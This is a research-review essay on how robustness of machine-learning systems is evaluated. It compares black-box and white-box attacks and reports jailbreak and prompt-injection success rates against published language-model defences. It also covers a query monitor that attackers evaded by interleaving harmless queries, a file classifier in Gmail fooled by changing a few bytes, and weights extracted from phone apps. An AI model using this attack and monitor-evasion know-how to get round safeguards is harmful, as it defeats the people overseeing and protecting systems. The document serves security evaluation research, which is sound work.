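One argument for black-box testing doesn't depend on how common black-box attackers are. The same black-box attack can run on an open-weight model, a commercial service or a model surrounded by filters. A gradient-based attack can't run on closed models, and it may not work through a filter even when the researchers have the model.

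Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues make this argument in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026). They want a standard attack for language models, as AutoAttack is for image classifiers. Their six criteria for it are the access it needs, whether it transfers to other models and requests, how harmful the resulting answers are, how much human work it takes, whether it adjusts to the target, and how efficient it is. They call an attack "adapting" if it adjusts automatically to the target's responses, to distinguish it from an adaptive attack in the usual sense, which takes an expert's work for each defence.

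Their own candidate, IHO, trains an attacking model using only a judge's scores of the target's answers. They compared it with GCG and several black-box attacks and allowed each main version 512 responses from the target per request. The table shows success rates on the 60 requests used in training. Circuit Breakers is a defence built into the model, and the detector is a separate program that replaces harmful answers with a refusal.

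| Target | GCG (white-box) | IHO (black-box) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with detector | cannot run | 55% |
| Llama-3-8B | 53% | 73% |
| Llama-3-8B with Circuit Breakers | 0% | 62% |
| Llama-3-8B with Circuit Breakers and detector | cannot run | 35% |

A benchmark that reported only white-box attacks would have two blanks here, and a 0% attack success rate for a defence that a black-box attacker could beat most of the time. But the blanks are for GCG, and a white-box attacker could run IHO instead.

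The results support using a strong black-box attack as a common baseline, but they come from IHO's designers, and the attack is less uniform than AutoAttack. IHO has to train on a target, and a version trained on one model does much worse on another that is considerably more or less robust. It also depends on its judge. Compared with labels from a team member who didn't know which attack had produced each answer, the automated judges overstated success by up to 213%. IHO still beat the strongest rival after the correction.

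Researchers also can't always test an attack that can, in theory, run on any system. Limbach and colleagues planned to test OpenAI's models, but OpenAI suspended their account during preliminary experiments, although they had a research grant for this kind of testing. They avoided Anthropic's models for similar reasons and chose GLM-5.3-Flash, a cheap reasoning model whose provider filters content. IHO succeeded against it 92.5% of the time when trained on a different model and 85.0% when trained on GLM itself, compared with 27.5% for the better of two rival methods. Companies' tolerance of testing therefore partly determined which commercial system has a published rate. A survey of such results will tend to leave out companies that detect and suspend testers, whose services may be harder to attack.

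### Results that nobody can repeat

A test on a commercial service may be realistic but impossible to repeat a month later. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, point out that companies update closed models without notice and often patch them after researchers report an attack. The patches protect users, but they make it "nearly impossible" to compare methods that researchers tested at different times. Outsiders also can't tell whether they are testing a model alone or one with several filters around it.

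For example, suppose one team's attack succeeds on 30% of requests to a chatbot in January, and another team's attack succeeds on 20% in June. These figures alone don't show which attack is better, because the company may have changed the chatbot in between. If the second team reruns the January attack in June and it succeeds on only 10% of requests, the second team's attack is probably the better one, and the company has made the chatbot harder to attack since January.

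Even rerunning an attack leaves some doubt about why its results changed. Schwinn and colleagues give the example of GCG's transfer attacks, which at first worked on large commercial models. Some of those models later resisted them, and outsiders can't tell whether the companies had made the models more robust or had just blocked this attack. If an attack works in January and fails in June, the failure may therefore be a poor guide to how well a new attack would work.

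Schwinn and colleagues recommend that academics work mainly on open-weight models, which don't change, and that companies offer researchers fixed versions of their services for a guaranteed period. They also present counterarguments, noting that real attackers have to get past input filters, output checks and account monitoring, and that a simplified test can miss weaknesses that exist only in the whole system. They add that people found some of the simplest jailbreaks by hand after automated attacks had missed them.

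The repeatability objection applies strongly to comparing commercial results from different months, but less to the weakest-attacker rule itself, because researchers can choose the attacker's access separately from whose model they attack. They can attack an open-weight model using only its inputs and outputs, as outsiders would, and anyone can repeat the test later. Limbach and colleagues did this with their detector. The result won't show how a particular company's service behaves, but a figure for that service only describes one system on one date anyway. Hong and colleagues treat such figures that way and store the provider, model name, settings and time with every result from a hosted model.

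Chao and colleagues partly remedy this by publishing the inputs and responses behind their figures, so that others can test the same inputs on a later version of a model. Companies can also train their models to refuse these inputs. Chao and colleagues regard this as a benefit, but the more companies do it, the sooner the published success rates go out of date.

### Privileges in software vulnerability scores

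People who favour reporting the weakest attacker sometimes compare the rule to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. One input to the score is "privileges required", the level of access an attacker must already have on the vulnerable system. All else being equal, a flaw that anyone can exploit scores higher than one that only an administrator can.

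Take a flaw that an attacker can exploit over a network, without special conditions or help from a user, and that completely compromises the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the system. In version 3.1, when the damage stays within the vulnerable component, the score is the sum of an impact part and an exploitability part, rounded up to one decimal place:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56)³] = 5.87

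Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × P × 0.85

The 0.56 is the weight for a complete loss of each of the three properties. The other fixed numbers stand for network access, low complexity and no user involvement, and P is the weight for privileges. If the attack requires no privileges, P is 0.85, exploitability is 3.89, and the total of 9.76 rounds up to 9.8. If it requires high privileges, P is 0.27, exploitability falls to 1.23, and the total of 7.11 rounds up to 7.2.

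CVSS version 4.0, which FIRST published in November 2023, keeps the same three levels of privilege but replaces the formula with scores for groups of similar flaws. The table gives scores for the same flaw in both versions, assuming in version 4.0 that the attack has no further requirements and does no damage to other systems.

| Privileges required | Version 3.1 | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8 | 9.3 |
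| Low | 8.8 | 8.7 |
| High | 7.2 | 8.6 |

CVSS supports the general idea that needing less access makes an attack more serious, but it doesn't justify dropping the result for the attacker with more access. A flaw that needs high privileges still scores 7.2, rated "high" severity, and in version 4.0 the penalty is only 0.7 points. The size of this penalty is a convention, and FIRST changed it considerably between versions.

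The comparison also fails because CVSS and AI security research use "access" differently. CVSS rates the authority an attacker needs on the victim's system, and scorers assume that the attacker knows the system's weaknesses well. White-box access is largely a matter of knowledge. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can compute its gradients without any authority on the systems of the company that uses it, so the attack would count as needing no privileges. CVSS also rates a single flaw and doesn't include a success rate, so it doesn't show whether a 30% success rate with little access is worse than 90% with a lot.

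### Reporting success against access and cost

A paper can avoid much of this by reporting how success changes with both access and spending. Invented paper A, with 30% black-box and 90% white-box, might look like this in full:

| Attacker sees | $1 per request | $10 per request | $100 per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | 12% | 30% | 52% |
| Text and probabilities | 15% | 44% | 70% |
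| Parameters | 40% | 75% | 90% |

The two original figures come from different budgets, so the 60-point gap between them overstates the effect of access to the parameters, which is 45 points at $10 and 38 points at $100. The table also changes how A compares with B. If B's researchers spent $100 per request to reach 45%, A's attack does better with the same access and budget, although B came first under the strict weakest-attacker rule.

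*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) plots results in roughly this way, drawing curves of risk against the attacker's compute and comparing models by how much compute it takes to reach a given risk. For GCG attacks prepared on a small surrogate model, the curves rise over the first steps and then flatten, so more compute would not have helped. A single success rate can't show whether the attacker ran out of compute or the attack had reached its limit. Transferred attacks also succeeded 2.5 times less often on JailbreakBench's requests than on HarmBench's, so a table like the one above needs to name the set of requests.

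Cost is harder to define than access. Limbach and colleagues count every stage, including training the attacking model, collecting the target's answers and judging them. Some of these costs are one-off, so the average cost per request depends on how many requests the attacker makes. If training an attack costs $600 and using it costs $1 per request, the average is $11 for 60 requests and $601 for one. The one-off cost and the cost per request therefore belong in separate columns. Prices also change, which is a reason to record queries, tokens and computing time as well as dollars.

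A complete entry for paper A's 30% could contain the following.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target | Exact model version, with the provider's filters on, tested 3–5 March |
| Requests | 100, from a named public set; 4% succeed without an attack |
| Access while preparing | Parameters of a different, open-weight model |
| Access during the attack | Text of the target's replies; knows that a filter exists but not how it works |
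| One-off cost | 20 hours on one graphics processor |
| Cost per request | 80 calls to the target and 200 to a helper model, about $10 |
| What counts as success | At least one harmful reply among the 80 |
| Judge | Named classifier and threshold; people confirmed 26 of the 30 successes |
| Result | 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of 22% to 40% |
| Records | Inputs, replies, settings and code, or the reason for withholding them |

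Tools already store much of this. Chao and colleagues record the number of queries, how many it took to get the first successful answer, and the tokens sent and received. Hong and colleagues also log calls to helper models, running time and the judge's decisions. But Shahriar and colleagues found only 14 published papers that reported the tokens or time an attack used.

Researchers disagree most about the last row. Chao and colleagues publish working jailbreaks so that others can check and reuse them. Limbach and colleagues plan to release their code and trained models but not the inputs those models produced, because anyone could use those inputs without skill or computing power.

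## Why defences are tested against the strongest attacker

The weakest-attacker rule suits the claim that an attack works, because an attack that succeeds with little access also works for attackers with more. Researchers who publish a defence claim that attacks will fail, and one failed attack doesn't show that others would fail too. To show that a system is safe, they have to look for the attacker most likely to break it.

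Suppose there are 20 different ways to attack a chatbot, and a new defence has a 90% chance of stopping each one. A test with a single attack will probably make the defence look good. But an attacker needs only one attack to work, and if the outcomes are independent, the chance that the defence stops all 20 is about 12%.

### From military ciphers to image classifiers

The advice to assume a well-informed enemy comes from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, published six rules for military ciphers. Armies had begun to send messages by telegraph, and an enemy could expect to capture some of the equipment and the people who used it. Kerckhoffs's second rule, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, was that a cipher should not have to be kept secret, so that it would cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. He also wanted users to be able to change the key whenever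 they liked. An army can replace a lost key quickly, but replacing a cipher that every unit uses is slow and expensive. The mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened the rule to "the enemy knows the system".

The principle lets the defender keep the key secret, so anyone who applies it to AI has to decide what counts as the key. In their 2019 guidance on testing image classifiers, Carlini and colleagues tell designers to assume that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works, even in a black-box threat model. They allow the defender small secrets, provided that each is easy to replace if it leaks and that nobody can learn it by querying the system. Random numbers that the system draws afresh for each input are acceptable, but a fixed random vector added to every output is not, because an attacker could work it out by comparing the output with what the model should have returned.

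A model's parameters seem to fail both conditions. Replacing them means retraining the model, and queries can reveal enough to train a useful surrogate. Carlini and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, and they accept that a paper about outsiders trying to fool a spam filter needs a very different evaluation from one about the worst case for a self-driving car. Kerckhoffs's principle by itself only requires testing against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence. The reason to also give the attacker the parameters is to find the worst case.

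Testing against the strongest attacker is useful even if nobody wants to attack the system. Carlini and colleagues compare a system that never fails with one that fails once in a billion random inputs. A million random tests would have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the difference. If a capable attacker searches for a failure and can't find one, that is much better evidence that the system won't fail by accident.

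A designer has to show that no attack succeeds, so the 2019 guidance finds no justification for testing a defence only against an attacker who doesn't know it exists. Carlini and David Wagner included such an attacker in a 2017 paper to show that some defences failed even then. The guidance records their regret at not making this purpose explicit and asks others not to cite the paper in support of the weak test.

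"Strongest" here means the strongest attacker that the defence is claimed to stop. If the claim covers only changes to a picture up to a certain size, an attack that makes larger changes doesn't refute it, although it may show that the defence has little practical use.

### SHIELD under four threat models

SHIELD, a 2018 defence for image classifiers, is an early case of researchers measuring one defence against several attackers. It compresses each picture with JPEG by randomly varying amounts, which is supposed to remove small malicious changes, and then takes a vote among four models' predictions to choose the label. Its designers tested it against an attacker who knew the models' architecture but didn't have their weights or know about the defence. They reported that attacks reduced accuracy by 16.3%, compared with 57.19% without the defence.

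A year later, *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (Cornelius, Das and colleagues, 2019) tested SHIELD again with a stronger gradient-based attack. Five of the six researchers had also worked on SHIELD. They used 1,000 pictures and let the attacker change each pixel by up to 16 steps out of 255. An attack counted as successful only if SHIELD gave the specific wrong label the attacker was aiming for, which was always the label to which the attacked models gave the lowest probability.

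| What the attacker has | Success rate | Pictures still classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 63.3% |
| Architecture only | 0% | 38.1% |
| Architecture and details of the defence | 0% | 21.4% |
| Everything, including all weights | 64.3% | 1.7% |

The weakest attacker and an attacker who knew all about the defence both made SHIELD misclassify many more pictures, but neither could control which wrong label it gave. The success rate would be 0% for both, so someone who applied the weakest-attacker rule to the success rates would report 0% and give the impression that SHIELD works. Someone who wants a face recognition system to take them for a specific employee needs to control the label, but someone who wants to slip a banned picture past a filter may not.

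An attacker who knew the defence could greatly reduce SHIELD's accuracy even without its weights. The attacker in the third row trained their own models on compressed pictures and practised the attack on those models. This reduced SHIELD's accuracy to 30.3% with one such model and 21.4% with four. An attacker who had the real weights of one of SHIELD's four models reduced it only slightly further, to 20.3%. Cornelius and colleagues consider the attacker without weights realistic, because many products use standard architectures with their own weights, and because there are so few known defences that an attacker could try them all.

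The researchers also tried to repair SHIELD. Its four models all started from the same pretrained model, which made them similar and easier to fool together. Training the four from scratch cut the success rate of the attacker with full access from 64.3% to 48.9%, but accuracy under attack was still only 2.2%.

Cornelius found another problem when his altered pictures worked against one implementation of SHIELD but not against the public code. The public code cropped every picture during evaluation, which the designers had not intended, and the original attacks did not account for this. Further experiments showed that the cropping was responsible for a significant part of the robustness reported in the original paper. In effect, the designers had unknowingly tested SHIELD against attackers who were unaware of one of its steps.

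### Twelve defences for language models

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions took the same approach to language models. For *The Attacker Moves Second*, they attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They criticise designers for usually testing such defences on fixed collections of old attacks, or with a standard automated attack that uses little computation and isn't adapted to the defence. They consider this worse than the practice in research on image classifiers a decade earlier.

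The defences fall into four groups: adding instructions to the prompt, training the model on examples of attacks, putting a separate filter before or after the model, and relying on a hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. The researchers considered three levels of access, from full parameters to finished text only, and assumed at each level that the attacker has a lot of computing power.

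"The Attacker Moves Second" tested 12 defences with four kinds of attack: gradient-based attacks, an attacking model trained by reinforcement learning (which rewards it for inputs that score well), an automated search in which a language model proposes inputs, and human attackers. The researchers chose the attacks they thought most likely to work against each defence and checked the successes by hand. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero.

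For example, AgentDojo's fixed-text attack got past two prompt-based defences as little as 1% of the time, while the search got past both more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist prompt injection, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Reinforcement learning reached 100% against Circuit Breakers, which GCG had never beaten in tests by Limbach and colleagues. Those tests used different requests, so the rates aren't strictly comparable, but a designer who had relied on GCG alone would have had a very misleading result.

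Attacks on MELON, one of the hidden-check defences, directly test Kerckhoffs's principle. The search succeeded 76% of the time without information about how MELON works, and 95% with the paper and the implementation. So keeping the design secret would have lowered the success rate by 19 percentage points, and only until an attacker learned it.

The appendix results for individual models are less uniform than the headline result. The table covers two of the four models in the search experiments. Each test used 80 pairs of a user task and an attacker goal from AgentDojo, and the search could send up to 800 queries per pair.

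| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
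| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never succeeds on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence. A paper that tested a new defence on this model with the fixed attack could truthfully report an attack success rate of 0% even if the defence did nothing.

Some defences also helped more than others. Spotlighting lowered the search's success on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, and PIGuard lowered it on Gemini from 100% to 71%. The researchers believe that a larger budget would make the rates on GPT-5 Mini high too, but they didn't test this. Because the search ran only once on each pair and its results vary a lot between runs, some of the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

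### Strong attackers without gradients

For image classifiers, a simple program that follows gradients breaks defences far more reliably than a person could, so researchers had good reason to treat a white-box test as the worst case. According to *The Attacker Moves Second*, gradient-based attacks on language models are still unreliable because small changes in wording can have large and unpredictable effects. The paper recommends attacks that work directly on text.

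The experiments are weak evidence for this finding, which is mostly a judgement based on experience and other people's work. The researchers ran a gradient-based attack against only one of the 12 defences, where it succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 98% for reinforcement learning. The AgentDojo study by Hofer and colleagues provides better support, since GCG did worse there than an otherwise identical attack that proposed changes at random.

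The strong attackers in the 2025 experiments didn't need the model's parameters, but they had more access than many outsiders. The reinforcement learning attacks used the probabilities that the model gave to particular words, which companies may not reveal. The search attacks used the filter's confidence score when attacking filters, and the agent's responses and tool calls in other tests. Someone who hides instructions in an email normally sees none of this, unless they can practise on their own account with the same product.

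The successful attacks needed few queries, though. In 31 of the 32 combinations of model and defence in the search experiments, including the undefended models, the median number of queries to the first success was below 100. These medians leave out the pairs on which the search failed, and they don't count its calls to the language models that proposed and scored the inputs. Still, many of the successful attacks would have stayed within the 100-query limit that some companies in the survey by Grosse and colleagues set for outsiders.

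People did even better, beating all 40 challenges in an online contest the researchers held. The challenges were based on AgentDojo, and the contest had more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, but they didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence.

The contest and the automated search had 29 scenarios in common. Participants collectively succeeded on all 29, and the search succeeded on 69%. This comparison favours the participants, because a scenario counted as beaten if any one of perhaps hundreds of them succeeded, while the search had a single run. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the search did better than the other two.

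In the contest's same challenges, only 0.4% to 0.9% of submissions succeeded against GPT-5 Mini behind Spotlighting, depending on how much reasoning the model did. If each submission had an independent 0.4% chance, 500 submissions would have about an 87% chance of at least one success, even though a company could say that its agent resists more than 99% of attacks. The rates also average over all participants, and the researchers say that many were inexperienced or sent the same thing repeatedly. The best participant's results matter more for a claim of safety than this average does.

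The strongest attacker should be defined by effort and ability to adapt to the defence, as well as by access. In 2025, the strongest attacker against a language model was often a person or a search program with only black-box access. A defence paper that reports a white-box test with GCG may therefore have missed much stronger attacks, even though it gave the attacker the most access.

### The case for testing against limited attackers

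Apruzzese and colleagues, who studied how real phishers and spammers work, disagree with part of this approach. They argue that threat models should include costs and that defences against limited attackers have value, because attackers usually want something, often money, and will give up if an attack costs more than it brings in.

A defence that a determined attacker could break may still be useful. Suppose each successful attack earns a fraudster $200, each attempt costs $5, and half of the attempts succeed. The fraudster makes $95 per attempt on average. A new defence lowers the success rate to 2%, so each attempt now loses $1 on average. The fraudster could develop a version of the attack that gets past the defence half the time, but this would cost $2,000. That only pays off after 22 attempts, so the defence would deter any fraudster who planned fewer. A test against the strongest attacker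 would measure a 50% success rate, the same as with no defence.

Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, go further and blame worst-case testing for the slow progress of defences. Following Athalye and colleagues, researchers give the attacker direct and unlimited access to a model, which isolates the model from the system around it. A defence then counts only if it is part of the model or filters its inputs, as is the case for all 31 defences against altered inputs in a popular software library. Monitoring users, limiting their queries or suspending their accounts doesn't count.

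They also think that reviewers are much stricter with defences than with attacks. In 2023, two leading security conferences accepted 21 papers on attacks that alter a model's inputs and only four on defences against them. Eykholt and colleagues quote a reviewer who rejected a defence because it seemed like a clever form of gradient masking, but who didn't name an attack that would break it.

Eykholt and colleagues' example of a lenient standard for attacks is a 2023 paper by Xu, Hao and colleagues on hospital records. In the paper's scenario, a doctor or nurse tries to look at a patient's file without setting off a detector of unusual access. The paper assumes that this person has the detector's parameters and knows much of the hospital's access log. In one experiment the attacker knows only part of the log, which Eykholt and colleagues put at about 24,700 of a week's 82,498 entries. A doctor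 who saw 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would observe 140 entries. Someone in the IT department might know more, but could probably bypass the detector altogether.

In one experiment, researchers added a monitor to an image classifier to show what a system can do that a model can't. The monitor remembered the last 50 queries and raised an alarm if a new one was too similar to an earlier one. Attackers have to send many similar pictures while they search for one that fools the classifier, and ordinary users rarely do. The classifier was adversarially trained, but without the monitor, all 100 attacks with Square, the black-box attack in AutoAttack, eventually succeeded. With the monitor, only 13 succeeded before the alarm went off. The monitor raised no false alarms on three sets of ordinary pictures and voice commands, the largest with 117,577 items.

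They then let the attacker adapt by sending harmless pictures between the suspicious ones, so that the suspicious ones would drop out of the monitor's memory. With 35 harmless rounds in between, 23 attacks succeeded, and with more than that, almost all did. Square needed about 15 rounds on average, so the attacker would have to send roughly 500 extra pictures. At the price Ilyas and colleagues quoted for an image-screening service, these would cost a little over a dollar.

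Eykholt and colleagues reply that the attacker first has to guess how much the monitor remembers, and that a wrong guess alerts the company. The delay also gives the company time to react. This is fair, but an attacker could open several accounts, or use ordinary-looking queries to train a surrogate and attack that instead. Eykholt and colleagues also tested a similar monitor against a white-box attack. That test is less informative, because someone who has the model can run the attack on their own computer, where there is no monitor.

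Their strongest point, that researchers should test systems as well as models, is compatible with adaptive testing. Their own experiment shows why adaptive testing is needed, since the monitor went from stopping 87% of attacks to stopping almost none. Designers who can't stop every attack can narrow their claims. A company might claim only that its system stops outsiders who see no scores and can send at most 100 queries. The fair test is then the strongest attack such outsiders could make with full knowledge of the monitor.

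### A day of computing

*The Attacker Moves Second* replies directly to the argument from cost. The researchers say they wanted to find out whether each defence works, not how hard it is to break. They accept that security can rest on computational difficulty, as it does in cryptography, but only if breaking the defence would take more computing than anyone has. A defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours doesn't meet that standard.

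No known defence for a language model offers security close to that of encryption. A common type of encryption key has 128 bits, so there are about 3.4 × 10^38 possible keys. A machine that tried a billion billion keys per second would need about ten trillion years to try them all.

The invented fraudster's one-off cost of $2,000 works much like a day on a cluster. It deters someone who plans ten attempts, but someone who plans 1,000 pays an extra $2 per attempt and still makes $93 on each. If the fraudster sells or publishes the method, everyone else gets it for almost nothing. The protection from a defence that is expensive to break therefore depends on whether an attacker pays once or for every target, and readers can't tell which from a single success rate.

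Both sides agree that a limited defence can be useful. Even the 2025 study says that filters can block some unsophisticated attacks and are worth having as part of a larger defence. The two sides disagree about the evidence a designer needs before calling a system robust. The stricter side has the better argument, because customers who read that a system is robust are unlikely to realise that it was tested only against attackers who made no effort to adapt.

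However, the 2025 study gives designers little help in choosing between imperfect defences, because it ignores how much effort an attack takes. Its appendix allows a rough comparison. On Gemini 2.5 Pro without a defence, the search needed a median of 13 queries to succeed. Spotlighting raised this to only 14. PIGuard raised it to 46 and stopped 29% of the attacks from succeeding within 800 queries, but the agent then completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%. *Risk Under Pressure* plots risk against the attacker's computing, which is a better way to report such trade-offs than a verdict of "broken" or "not broken".

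### Attackers who know more than they could today

*Alignment Under Pressure* (Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models trained to resist jailbreaks and prompt injection should be tested against attackers who know more than any real attacker is now likely to. Papers on recent defences of this kind report attack success rates near zero, even against GCG. But GCG has to search an extremely large number of possible texts, so it may fail only because the search is difficult, and the model may still have inputs that would break it. An attacker with extra knowledge has a better chance of finding them.

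A weakness that only the strongest attacker can find still matters, even if the defence stops every attacker who exists. If an insider publishes an input that defeats the defence, anyone can copy it without the special knowledge needed to find it. An attacker who is unrealistic today may also become realistic if information leaks or search methods improve, and a company can't easily recall a model that it has already released for download. However, it would be wrong to quote the test result as the present risk to the public, since it doesn't show how long an ordinary attacker would take to find the weakness.

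More recent work suggests that designers still often skip even the basic adaptive test. *One Step to the Side* (2026) surveys 15 defences against malicious fine-tuning, in which someone removes a model's safeguards by training it further on harmful examples. Designers had largely tested these defences only against fixed attacks that were not adapted to them. The survey finds that the defences share the weakness of obscuring or misdirecting the attacker's path, much as older image defences produced misleading gradients. Some are meant for open-weight models, whose attackers can keep adapting indefinitely without the developer noticing.

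## When attackers have the weights or a similar model

Open-weight models are the clearest case of real attackers having white-box access, but outsiders can also get it to systems that look closed. A phone app may put its model on every customer's device, a private service may rely on a published component, and a thief or an employee may copy a company's secret weights. Few respondents to the survey by Grosse and colleagues gave outsiders access to both the model and its inputs, but they may not have known about all these routes.

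### Gmail's file classifier

Gmail scans attachments for malware in stages. After a quick check for known malware, a router identifies the file type and sends the file to a scanner for that type. One of the routers is Magika, a neural network that Google also released as open source. If Magika misclassifies a PDF, the file may go to a scanner that isn't designed to detect malicious PDFs.

Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, attacked this step with Gmail's permission in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025). They sent test files through Gmail and concluded that it used exactly the published parameters, so anyone could have run a white-box attack on this part of a closed service.

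The test covered 1,130 files, ten of each type that Magika recognised, and measured the attacker's budget in bytes changed. Five bytes were enough to fool Magika 90% of the time when the files didn't have to keep working. Repeating the attack on seven common file types, with changes that kept the files working, took 13 bytes for a 90% success rate. With no limit on the number of bytes changed, this second attack always succeeded.

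These rates measure how often Magika misclassified files, not how often malware reached a victim. The researchers demonstrated the whole attack only as a proof of concept, by sending a malicious PDF to another of their own accounts. They chose a PDF that popular antivirus scanners missed, and had to alter the attachment in a way that could make some recipients less likely to open it. They write in their abstract that fooling Magika would "thereby allow us to send malware files over Gmail", so readers could easily mistake the 90% for a success rate against Gmail.

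Apruzzese and colleagues expect attackers to avoid gradients because cruder methods usually take less work. Nasr and colleagues think Gmail was an exception, since fooling Magika took much less work than disguising malware from a specialised scanner. Their argument is about what would make sense for an attacker, and they don't report any criminal attacking Magika this way.

### Keeping the production model private

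The obvious fix was to stop using the public parameters. Nasr and colleagues retrained Magika from a different random start and attacked it using only a similar copy. Changing ten bytes succeeded 35% of the time. They compare this with 90% for the white-box attack, but that attack had already reached 90% with five bytes, so the gap at ten is probably wider. However, an attacker who knows the architecture and training code can train more copies and prepare the attack on all of them together. As the number of copies grew, the success rate approached that of the white-box attack.

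Other fixes had similar problems. Changing which parts of a file the private model reads made transfer attacks much harder, but an attacker who trained thousands of copies could still succeed more than 90% of the time. Adversarial training against ten-byte changes reduced accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, and training against 15-byte changes reduced it to below 90%.

The defence Google deployed uses a secret key and one round of AES, a standard encryption method, to scramble each file before the model reads it. The researchers tested it against an attacker who knew the method and trained 512 models with other keys. Even a well-resourced attacker needed to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. The defence follows Kerckhoffs's principle fairly closely, because the attacker may know everything except the key. Replacing the key means training a new model, which is practical because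 the classifier is small enough for researchers to train hundreds. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with the production parameters or a large enough query budget could still succeed.

### Models inside phone apps

Some apps run their models on the phone, partly to avoid sending users' data elsewhere. Anyone who installs such an app has the model's file, but the most common format for these files, TensorFlow Lite, doesn't support computing gradients. Earlier researchers therefore attacked these models through surrogate models.

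*Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2024) examines how much protection the format gives. The researchers collected 173,905 Android apps released in 2021 and 2022, found TensorFlow Lite software in 674, and extracted 244 models. Existing tools converted only 16 of these models into a form that can compute gradients, while the researchers' own tool converted 226 (92.6%).

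They then attacked nine image classifiers from an earlier study and a public model library, chosen because suitable test pictures were available. One attacker used the converted copy. The other trained a similar public model further for the same task and used it as a surrogate. The table gives success rates for four of the nine classifiers. The larger limit on altering the picture is a hundred times the smaller one.

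| Classifier | Converted copy, small limit | Surrogate, small limit | Converted copy, large limit | Surrogate, large limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (ImageNet) | 89.03% | 4.56% | 99.65% | 10.23% |
| Plants | 72.31% | 2.64% | 99.92% | 41.40% |
| Sign language | 0.60% | 0% | 100% | 12.42% |
| Plant disease | 0.80% | 0% | 100% | 1.96% |

Zhou and colleagues summarise their result as a rise in attack success rate from 10.23% to 89.03% with changes a hundred times smaller. On the ImageNet classifier, 10.23% is the surrogate's rate at the large limit on the size of changes, and 89.03% is the converted copy's rate at the small limit. The surrogate's rate at the small limit was 4.56%. The summary also doesn't hold for every model. At the small limit, the converted copy succeeded less than 3% of the time on four of the nine classifiers. At the large limit, it succeeded at least 96%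 of the time on all nine, compared with 2% to 41% for the surrogate.

The surrogate attacker had only one surrogate model per target, and the Gmail study suggests that more would have helped, so the gap probably overstates what an attacker gains by recovering the real model. An attacker who owns the phone can also query the app's model as often as they like without a company tracking the queries, which makes even a black-box attacker unusually strong here. For example, someone targeting a banknote-recognition app could develop an attack at home and then use it on other people's phones.

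The 244 models amount to about one for every 700 apps. That count covers a single format and doesn't account for how many people use each app, so it is a poor measure of how many users are exposed.

### What to call a transfer attack

Nasr and colleagues call the attacker with 512 surrogate models "black-box" because the attacker can't see the production model's parameters. But this attacker knows the architecture and training method, which is closer to grey-box access, and uses the surrogates' gradients throughout. The term "black-box" also covers an attacker who knows nothing about the target and prepares an attack on an unrelated public model.

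| What the attacker had | Label | Bytes changed | Success against Magika |
|---|---|---|---|
| The production parameters | White-box | 5 | 90% |
| One retrained copy | Black-box | 10 | 35% |
| Models trained with other keys, against the final defence | Black-box | 50 | 20% |

The rates aren't directly comparable because the byte limits and defences differ. But a reader couldn't tell from the labels alone that the last attacker needed far more computation than the one above, or that both knew a great deal about the target.

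A results table should describe access to the target and to the surrogate in separate columns. The target column would show what the attacker could see and how many queries they sent, including any used to choose among candidate inputs. An attacker who tries 100 candidates on the target and keeps the best is using queries as well as transfer. The surrogate column would show how many models the attacker used and how they relate to the target, for example as retrained copies, smaller models from the same family or unrelated models. Whether the attack uses gradients belongs with the description of the method.

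If the surrogate has the same parameters as the target, the result is white-box, even if the attacker never interacted with the product while preparing. This was the case with Magika before the fix. The phone-app attacks belong in the same category. Zhou and colleagues prepared each input on a converted copy of the model and then used it on the original. These were technically transfer attacks, but each copy's accuracy was within 1.4 percentage points of the original's for all nine classifiers.

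Under the weakest-attacker rule, a summary would lead with the result for the surrogate least similar to the target. That is reasonable if closely related models are hard to get. If the developer has published one, an attacker who uses it is just as realistic, so the summary should give that result too.

### Stolen weights, insiders and retraining

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes model theft among the risks that outside auditors should examine at AI companies. It is hard to know how often models are stolen, because a company may not notice a theft and has little reason to announce one. If a thief publishes the weights, many attackers gain white-box access.

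Employees may already have the access they need to copy the model. Those who want to damage the company could probably do so more easily in other ways, as in Raff and colleagues' hospital example. But for an employee who wants to use the model for something it refuses to do, copying it may be the easiest way.

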